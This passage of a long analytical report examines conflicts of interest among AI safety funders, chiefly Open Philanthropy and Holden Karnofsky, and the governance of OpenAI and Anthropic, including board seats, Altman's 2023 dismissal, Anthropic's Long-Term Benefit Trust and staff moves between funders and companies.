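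Apart from the documents, there are only a few recollections. One defender of the grant, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another person recalled an Open Philanthropy employee crediting the seat with positive changes that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. Both accounts may be accurate, but the second is hearsay, and outsiders can't check it because the changes are confidential.

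Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Some observers have guessed that he recommended Helen Toner, who joined the board that year. His relationship with Amodei, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017, therefore ended the direct influence that the grant had secured. Although nobody could have been expected to foresee Anthropic, it was foreseeable that a director about to marry into an OpenAI employee's family might have to leave if that family fell out with OpenAI.

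### Open Philanthropy's own test

When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy listed three questions for judging it later. They test most of the argument's premises too.

OpenAI clearly remained one of the few leading AI groups, as Open Philanthropy had predicted. It released ChatGPT, and by the time of the trial investors valued it at $852 billion. The prediction was impressive because OpenAI had only about 50 employees and little revenue apart from donations when Open Philanthropy made it. AI has also advanced quickly enough that the first premise, arrival within 20 years, no longer sounds speculative.

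The record is much worse on whether Open Philanthropy was still well aligned with OpenAI's leaders. In September 2017, six months after Open Philanthropy called the leadership "highly value-aligned" with itself, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", referring to artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI wanted to build. They also admitted that the thought of financial returns had influenced their decisions. If the founders were this unsure of one another's motives, an outside funder could hardly have been confident about them. By 2021 Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, reportedly in part over safety.

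The evidence on whether the partnership changed OpenAI's conduct is the thin record of Karnofsky's time on the board. The partnership may also have changed Open Philanthropy's thinking. Karnofsky surely learned something from his four years there, but critics point to a gap in his knowledge. When asked in 2022 about non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI, which forbid people to criticise the company, he said he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. This is weak evidence about his work as a director, because directors often leave such contracts to managers and he had been off the board for a year. Still, a funder might hope to learn about such agreements from a board seat.

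Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the three-year term, to decide on renewal, but it never promised to publish them. In April 2024 its web page about the grant still had no later review, so outsiders do not know whether the deeper review took place or what it concluded. A published review would have been more useful for this grant than for almost any other in the field, because the grant's main benefit was influence that outsiders could not observe.

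### The endorsement argument

Within weeks of the grant, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Ben Hoffman, 2017) argued that OpenAI must have been getting something besides money for the seat, most likely approval. The $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. Some people had therefore called the seat cheap, but Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it couldn't explain why OpenAI gave up the seat. He argued that by becoming a material supporter, the leading funder of AI safety was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so it would make those grantees look minor.

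In the comments, one reader doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and was hiring whomever it wanted. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only so that it could refuse other organisations more easily. Another reader had never heard anyone say that Open Philanthropy's involvement proved OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he had in mind a newcomer deciding a year later where to work or donate. The newcomer would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, notice that the other safety organisations, which depended on Open Philanthropy for funding, were not criticising OpenAI, and take their silence for agreement.

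A more ordinary explanation is that young companies routinely give board seats to major investors. One defender of the grant later described Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in. On this account, OpenAI gave up little by offering the seat because it expected to get along with its directors. That would explain the low price without any trade in reputation, but it also suggests that the seat may have carried little influence.

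The best objection came from another commenter, who pointed out that a pledge of $1 billion is different from $1 billion in the bank, and that $30 million might be a significant share of what OpenAI could actually spend. The later figures prove this commenter right, so Hoffman's inference from the low price fails. Hoffman's answer was that if the sum was large for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organisation he thought would increase the danger from AI, which he considered a poor way to promote safety.

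Hoffman's worry about newcomers has held up better than his argument about the price. People motivated by safety did go to work at OpenAI. One of the grant's strongest defenders has said that its main possible downside was this endorsement of OpenAI, and has guessed that such people sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years. If that guess is roughly right, the endorsement mattered far more than the money. The defender also thought that the grant was not responsible for most of them joining, and that having them inside OpenAI was probably good on balance.

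### Worst decision or best grant

After OpenAI's commitment to safety came into doubt, a critic on a forum popular with AI safety researchers called the grant one of the worst decisions in the field. The critic argued that OpenAI had put progress ahead of safety, and that this was predictable because companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. The critic concluded that the people responsible for the grant should lose some of their authority and that objective third parties should re-examine their other major decisions. The critic also estimated that $30 million could have run an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, for about a decade, or for about four years at the institute's later size.

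Others replied that a bad result doesn't mean the decision was obviously bad when it was made, and that the critic had neglected the grant's purpose. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI to gain influence over it, not simply to make it grow faster. Some thought the mistake was failing to keep the board seat. A harsher commenter answered that if Open Philanthropy had paid for a chance to influence OpenAI from the inside, it had used that chance terribly. Another commenter defended the grant as quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made.

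On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been harmful overall, and guessed that it cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also thought the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions, though he did not name one that he had changed. His verdict on the grant is garbled in the transcript, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants.

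His distinction between the grant and the company is sound, but it makes his argument depend mainly on the board seat, the part of the story with the least public evidence.

### OpenAI without the grant

OpenAI was already running when Open Philanthropy's grant arrived, so it would certainly have existed without the funder. Defenders often point this out, which corrects a real misunderstanding, but serious critics did not claim otherwise. They compared the actual OpenAI with one that had less money or had to accept worse terms from someone else.

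One critic suggested thinking of AI research as drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of producing a result good enough to attract huge investments. The roughly $105 million that OpenAI's nonprofit raised from other donors would give a 65% chance of at least one such result, and adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million would raise that to 74%. If other donors would have supplied $20 million of the $30 million anyway, the grant added only about three percentage points. The probabilities are invented, and real researchers learn from their failures, but the example shows why the grant's effect depends so heavily on whether other donors would have replaced it.

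Without the grant, OpenAI might well have found the money elsewhere. The defender who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky also reviewed messages from the time, and concluded that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner, or that the original backers would have given more. This defender even hoped that the grant had slowed things down. That is possible, but Musk was withholding money by August 2017, so he may not have given more. An earlier for-profit is more plausible, since the founders were already trying to create one. It could have been better or worse for safety, because it might have brought in more money sooner or left OpenAI in a weaker position to bargain with investors.

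The lack of known achievements from the board seat since 2017 counts against the grant, but not heavily. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the seat produced an important change, and a 40% chance that news of such a change would have come out by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate of the first chance to about 38%. If confidentiality agreements cut the chance of hearing to 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. People who started out optimistic can therefore reasonably remain so.

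Open Philanthropy's 2017 decision to fund OpenAI looks more defensible than its handling of the board seat afterwards. It correctly judged that OpenAI would become a major company and gained access early, with a grant that OpenAI needed more than most people realised. But that access depended on one person, whose family ties eventually forced him off the board, and Open Philanthropy did not tie the money to any public commitment that would have outlasted him.

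## Directors, observers and trustees who come from safety philanthropy

Karnofsky was the last Open Philanthropy executive on OpenAI's board, but other people from safety philanthropy have since helped govern frontier companies. They include two of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an early director of Anthropic, and most of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Several of them owed duties to two organisations whose interests could differ.

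### What each role owes

Directors owe their company duties of care and loyalty. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, holding a second post elsewhere does not reduce those duties. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share. Signal paid $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The court held that the two men owed the same duty to both companies, so they could not work on the deal for Signal alone, though they could have stayed out of it entirely.

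What loyalty requires also depends on the organisation's purpose. OpenAI's directors in 2023 served a charity that controlled a business, so the charity's mission came ahead of investors' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must instead balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

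A grant officer who sits on a company's board owes the funder candid advice about grants, which usually doesn't conflict with the board role. But suppose the officer learns at a board meeting that the company's next model has failed an internal safety test, and a laboratory then asks the funder for money to test that model. The officer knows the grant would be unusually valuable but can't tell colleagues why without breaching the company's confidence. Keeping quiet would withhold the officer's most useful information from the funder. Recusal would avoid the breach, but the funder would still lose its specialist's advice when it needs it.

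| Role | Power | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Voting director | One vote on the chief executive and other major decisions | To the company and the purposes in its charter |
| Board observer | Attends and speaks, with no vote | Usually only what a contract requires, such as confidentiality |
| Trustee of Anthropic's Trust | Helps to elect and remove most directors, and advises the company | To the purpose of the Trust |

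Observers are much freer than directors to serve interests other than the company's. In *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US appeals court declined to treat two non-voting board participants as directors, partly because their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them there. Observers can still hear confidential plans and argue in board meetings, though, so one whom the directors respect may have more influence than some of the directors.

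### Who dismissed Altman, and why

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outsiders were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

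Toner and McCauley both had ties to the funders. Toner had left Open Philanthropy years earlier, but she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the British charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. A theory spread that effective altruists, or their donors, were behind Altman's removal. At Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, an OpenAI lawyer asked him about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, and Karnofsky's link to Anthropic.

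Toner and McCauley had only two of the board's six votes, which counts against the theory. So does the role of Sutskever, who did much of the pushing for Altman's removal. He testified that he had been considering it for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought they should dismiss Altman. He said D'Angelo had most likely asked for the memo. D'Angelo was not known as an effective altruist. He sat on the board of Asana, the software company that Moskovitz then ran, and the two men knew each other from the early days of Facebook, but this ties him to a funder more than to AI safety.

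The directors' own explanations were mostly about honesty. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported Toner's complaint that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. At the 2026 trial, according to Fortune (2026), she said the decision was partly due to concerns Sutskever had confided, and described "a pattern of behavior". The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development.

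Toner has an obvious interest in defending what she did. Sutskever's account helps corroborate hers because he had no comparable tie to the funders and publicly regretted his part within days. But he admitted that many of his examples came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked them with the other people involved. There is good evidence that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but weaker evidence for each charge against him.

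Toner's two roles had already caused friction. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper for her research centre that compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI. Sutskever thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her. A think-tank researcher ought to publish honest findings, but a director would normally raise such criticism with the board first, so it was probably unwise to combine the roles on this subject. Still, Toner's duty was to OpenAI's mission, which did not require her to prefer OpenAI's products to a rival's.

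This also makes sense of a remark that alarmed OpenAI's executives. They told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that it would be consistent. A director of an ordinary company could hardly defend saying this, but it was a coherent position at a charity whose purpose was to make AI benefit humanity. Even Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right, though he was sure that these were not such circumstances.

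### The talks with Anthropic

Over the weekend after the dismissal, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about the proposal, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call. He was very unhappy about the proposal, but found his fellow directors "a lot more supportive" and recalled Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were.

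Toner quickly disputed the story on social media, according to Marketing AI Institute. Its article says Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but his testimony was more cautious, as he said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Reuters reported during the crisis that the board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger and about replacing Altman, and that he had declined. It seems clear that the talks took place, but Toner's part in them is unsettled, since Sutskever was recalling a chaotic weekend almost two years later.

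The merger talks with Anthropic started after Altman had gone, when OpenAI's board urgently needed someone to run the company. Dario Amodei was an obvious person to ask because he knew OpenAI from the inside. The talks understandably fed suspicion, since Anthropic's investors, including Moskovitz, might have gained a great deal from a merger. Sutskever did not describe any funder taking part in Altman's dismissal, although OpenAI's lawyer had practically invited him to draw the connection.

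A weaker version of the theory is easier to defend. Two of the three outside directors came from the circle around the safety funders, and people from that circle were probably more willing than most to put the mission ahead of the business. But OpenAI had said that its nonprofit board existed to put the mission first.

### Muehlhauser and Moskovitz at Anthropic

Luke Muehlhauser is a much clearer example of dual loyalty than Toner, who no longer worked for a funder when she joined OpenAI's board, because he worked for one while he was a director of Anthropic. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 and came to lead its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He was on Anthropic's board by 2023 and left in May 2024, when the company announced a new director, Jay Kreps. Anthropic said that Muehlhauser wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said that the seat conflicted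 with that work and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

One observer saw no conflict, and thought something was very wrong at Anthropic if a director could not also argue for strong regulation. Another wondered why Muehlhauser found the conflict unmanageable, since Open Philanthropy seemed to fund few campaigns for particular policies and Anthropic supported most of those campaigns' goals.

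A director of a public benefit corporation can sincerely support a law that costs the company money, but Muehlhauser also decided which policy groups to recommend for funding, and those groups could not know whether criticism of Anthropic would count against them. The second observer's point makes the conflict look milder but doesn't remove it. If a funder with a director at Anthropic pays mainly for policies that Anthropic likes, outsiders cannot tell whether the two simply agree. Muehlhauser was right to leave and could reasonably have left earlier.

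Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, was also a board observer there for a time, although the dates are unclear. He had no vote, but what he heard at board meetings could affect his opinion of the company and its critics for years, which matters because he and Tuna were Open Philanthropy's main donors. Muehlhauser could resolve his conflict by giving up one of his two jobs, but Moskovitz would still be a main donor if he stopped attending meetings.

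### The trustees

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Most trusts benefit particular people, but this one is a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve a stated aim (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors and entitles them to advance notice of certain major actions. They do not manage the company or set its strategy.

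Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | From 2023; gone by October 2026 |
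| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | From 2023; gone by October 2026 |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly a managing director of GiveWell | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | Until August 2026 |
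| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

All five original trustees had led or held a senior post at an organisation that Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures funded. These were Matheny's RAND, Christiano's research centre, Bahl's Evidence Action, Robinson's Centre for Effective Altruism, and GiveWell, where Shah had worked. Robinson had also been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. Fontaine, a later trustee, runs a think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI.

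Matheny's case resembles Muehlhauser's. Anthropic said he stepped down to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work. That same month, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million in 2023 and RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Christiano left to work on AI safety for the US government.

These departures reduced the funders' presence on the Trust, but they also removed its two best-known experts on AI risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Because one funder pays for so much AI safety work, Anthropic may struggle to find trustees who know the field well and have never depended on that funder. Bernanke and Stubbs are more independent of it, but neither became known for work on AI safety.

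### "Financially disinterested"

Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". Anthropic also used the phrase "financially disinterested" when it announced the Trust in 2023, meaning that trustees have no financial stake in the company. This is a real protection, because a trustee who owned millions of dollars' worth of shares would have a strong reason to avoid anything that might lower the price, such as delaying a dangerous model.

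A person who owns no shares can still depend on someone who does. *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust* (Wiggers, 2025) listed Robinson as a trustee and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, and so largely from Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic. Suppose the trustees had considered a director who was likely to slow the company down, and Moskovitz had strongly objected. Robinson, who had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price, would still have had a good deal to lose by offending the donor who paid for most of the centre's work.

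There is no sign that Moskovitz ever put such pressure on a trustee, and he might have wanted Anthropic to be more cautious. The dependence was still a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, and a serious one for someone whose whole organisation relied on one donor. It is weaker for Shah or Fontaine, because their organisations have many other supporters. "Financially disinterested" is therefore accurate about share ownership, but it was misleading about the first trustees if readers took it to mean that they had no financial connection to Anthropic's owners.

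Another gap is that a trustee who owns no shares might still want an executive post at the company, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer one. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He may not have considered such a move while he was a trustee.

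A trustee who runs a large charity might also reasonably hope for future donations from Anthropic and its founders. Anthropic has put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to philanthropic organisations, and its founders have promised most of their wealth to charity.

### How far the founders and employees can overrule the Trust

On paper, the Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

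The Trust was slow to use this power. It was due to elect three of the then five directors by November 2024, but its appointees did not outnumber the others until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors on each side and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, so the Trust had gone months without the majority it was entitled to.

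Under a new arrangement in the October prospectus, a company owned by the founders receives a single special share immediately before the public offering is completed. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and decides the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can direct it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

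The founders' share alone does not let them choose most of the board. But the prospectus provides for a special class of stock that the company will issue to employees other than the founders after the offering. This stock carries votes only on limited matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. A large enough majority of stockholders could already change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but the new arrangement gives people inside the company a central role in any override.

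There is a decent argument for such a safeguard, since trustees can make mistakes. A paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's but said that it had not solved the underlying tension. But the prospectus would let people with some of the largest financial stakes overrule trustees who have none. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and many employees also own shares. A founder who gave away 98% of those shares would still have a say over the controlling vote.

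The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so its trustees could become much more powerful once enough founders have left.

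## Marriage, friendship and staff moves between funders and companies

Muehlhauser could end his conflict of interest by resigning from Anthropic's board. Conflicts that come from a marriage or an old friendship are harder to end, and few people would want a funder to ask them to end the relationship. Personal ties are also harder for outsiders to see than board seats, though the most important one in AI safety is unusually visible because both people are prominent and one of them has often discussed it in public.

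### Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei

Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. They married five months later, in August 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*. Amodei became a vice president at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and is now its president and board chair. For Anthropic's first two years, Karnofsky was married to its president while running Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. He shared that job with Alexander Berger from 2021.

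One critic thinks the problem began before Anthropic existed. Both Amodeis became vice presidents at OpenAI after Karnofsky joined its board, and the critic argues that these titles probably helped them raise money for Anthropic. Even if they did, that does not show that Karnofsky influenced either promotion. Dario Amodei was already one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2017.

When Anthropic was new, Karnofsky told an interviewer that he and his wife had equity in it and that he was "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be". He has also said that he has a financial interest in OpenAI through her. He once left both holdings out of a post because he expected readers to assume that his wife owned a lot of Anthropic. He added them after someone asked, and conceded that he should have mentioned OpenAI from the start.

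Someone who owns shares in two rival companies has less reason to favour either one, but could lose money on both if a rule slowed the whole industry. In 2024 a forum user suggested to Karnofsky that he might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that he had a significant conflict of interest that wasn't going away. He also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he argued for would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

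### How much money is involved

Karnofsky declined to say how much equity his wife had because he thought readers had enough context without the figure. In July 2025, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin knows the field well, but he put the family's stake at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, a range wide enough to suggest that readers did need the figure.

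The real figure was probably higher even then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used Anthropic's prospectus to calculate that each founder owns about 1.4% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, when a 1.4% stake would have been worth $840 million. Amodei's percentage was probably larger at the time, because Anthropic has since sold many new shares.

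By the autumn of 2026, Daniela Amodei had about 241.4 million Anthropic shares, counting options and stock units. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* valued the founders' holdings at the offer price of $83 a share. At that price, a 1% change in Anthropic's value is worth about $200 million to the family. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, said in 2023 that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that she had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. If she keeps the pledge, the couple will still have about $4 billion from Anthropic at the offer price.

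In 2024 Karnofsky gave three reasons why his wife did not plan to sell or give away all her shares. The decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, even if she held no equity. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is much weaker now that the founders' voting power rests mainly on their special share.

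His third reason is partly right. Selling the shares would not make him neutral, because he would still care about his wife's work and reputation. But a larger secondary interest makes a conflict more serious, and $20 billion adds a very large interest to a husband's ordinary loyalty.

### What Karnofsky gave up, and when

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in stages. *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* announced that he would step away on 8 March 2023, for about three months and possibly longer, to work directly on AI safety. He wanted to begin with safety standards, meaning documented expectations that AI companies will not build or release systems that are too dangerous. Companies would enforce these standards themselves at first, and governments might later.

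Karnofsky never returned to his old job. He helped run the organisation through July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. Berger became sole chief executive, and Karnofsky took a narrower post as director of AI strategy. In 2024 he left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer did much grantmaking and thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage.

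That was a good reason to leave, but it had applied for some time. Anthropic was more than two years old when he went on leave, and about three when he left for good. In the meantime, anyone who asked Open Philanthropy for money to criticise Anthropic was applying to an organisation led, at least in part, by the husband of Anthropic's president. A sensible applicant might have toned down the proposal without being asked.

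Karnofsky no longer had authority over grants after he left, but he still had relationships with the people who make them. In Open Philanthropy's announcement of Berger's promotion, Karnofsky mentioned that the two had worked together since 2011. A Coefficient Giving officer who considers a grant to one of Anthropic's critics today may be assessing criticism of the wife of one of the funder's founders, and perhaps of that founder's own work.

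### The job at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the move. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in February, in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was a "member of technical staff", a title he says almost everyone there has. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, so he is outside his wife's direct line of management, although Kaplan co-founded the company with her.

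Anthropic should have expected people to care about this hire, who was married to its president and had co-founded the field's largest funder. Companies rarely announce hires at that level, but a short notice in January would have taken very little effort.

Karnofsky's explanation for taking the job at Anthropic is persuasive. He told 80,000 Hours that nonprofits can offer neutrality, but that he wasn't neutral and people were right to see him that way. He would face many of the drawbacks of working at Anthropic wherever he worked, so he might as well have the advantages. The move also made his conflict of interest easier to understand, because readers expect an Anthropic employee to have a stake in the company, while a think-tank scholar with the same stake has to keep explaining it.

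When they spoke, much of his work was on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. He also led its threat modelling, working out what harm future systems might do and what would prevent it. He helped set security priorities and hoped to persuade the company to plan for the risk that people would use AI to seize power.

The Responsible Scaling Policy soon tested Karnofsky's claim that he argues for things that lower the value of his family's shares. Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy on 24 February, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits him with leading its development. This version dropped several earlier commitments. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of them was a promise not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

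Anthropic argued that if it stopped to put safeguards in place while others carried on, less responsible companies would take the lead. A second argument was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In his own *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy.

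These are serious arguments, and people without shares could accept them. But removing a promise that might have halted Anthropic's main business probably made the company more valuable, so this is at least one large exception to Karnofsky's description of what he argues for.

People disagree about whether Karnofsky changed his mind after joining. One person in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found his comments on commitments consistent over time. Another disagreed, pointing out that he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. By July 2025 he was telling Wiblin that companies were unwise to make ironclad promises. He could have learned this from six months of trying to make such a policy work, or he could have adopted the view that suited his colleagues and family, and he may not know which. He told Wiblin that he did not feel he cared about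 money, but that worries about his stake were legitimate and he did not expect people to take his word for it.

### Friends

Friendships are even harder to assess, because no filings record them and most people would find it strange to declare them. When Wiblin asked how outsiders could decide whether to trust an AI company, Karnofsky advised them to look at its whole record and its people. He said he had a bit of an advantage because he knew Anthropic's founders "extremely well". He surely knows things about their characters that a stranger could not, but he also has more reason to think well of them.

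Trust between friends can also replace other safeguards. One defender of the 2017 grant to OpenAI admitted that it would have looked highly suspicious without a lot of trust in Karnofsky. Such trust is a reasonable way to judge a friend, but it doesn't help people who have never met him. A critic replied that such a severe conflict of interest makes anyone's judgement unreliable, however honest they are.

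People at Anthropic have sometimes played down these ties. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes Daniela Amodei telling Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization". The post cites Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky and Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

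The post is right that these answers give readers the wrong impression of how close the two circles are. But that closeness doesn't mean Amodei shares her husband's opinions. Karnofsky has complained that people assume he agrees with Anthropic on an issue because of his marriage, and he says they have been wrong more than once.

### People who have worked on both sides

Staff moves are easier to document than friendships. All eight people in the table have worked for or advised a safety funder, and have also worked for or helped govern a frontier company.

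| Person | At a funder | At a company | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017 | OpenAI researcher in 2017; Anthropic co-founder since 2021 | Both at once |
| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017 | OpenAI researcher in 2017; trustee of Anthropic's Trust, 2023 to April 2024 | Both at once |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded and led Open Philanthropy; left in 2024 | OpenAI director, 2017 to 2021; Anthropic staff since January 2025 | Both at once, then funder to company |
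| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, since 2015 | Anthropic director by 2023, until May 2024 | Both at once |
| Helen Toner | Former Open Philanthropy employee | OpenAI director, 2021 to 2023 | Funder first |
| Zachary Robinson | Former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy | Trustee of Anthropic's Trust from 2023; gone by October 2026 | Funder first |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, early 2019 to October 2025 | Anthropic staff since November 2025 | Funder to company |
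| Page Hedley | Former AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy | Earlier, policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI | Company first |

These are prominent cases, so their proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Still, half of the eight people held both kinds of role at once, which is more serious than holding one after the other. Amodei and Christiano are the clearest examples of company employees who advised a safety funder on its grants. Only Karnofsky and Carlsmith left a funder and later took an ordinary job at a company, the usual meaning of "revolving door".

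After his time at OpenAI and Longview, Hedley co-founded Guidelight, one of a group of organisations that want to evaluate AI companies independently. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses Hedley's career to argue that such groups are too entangled with the industry and its philanthropists for the public to trust them. To the objection that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds, Bak-Coleman replies that the problem is the structure, not anyone's intentions. That seems too sweeping, because a structure made up of people with no remaining stake in a company is less worrying than one made up of shareholders. A former employee may also be the critic best able to recognise a misleading statement.

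### Joe Carlsmith's reasons

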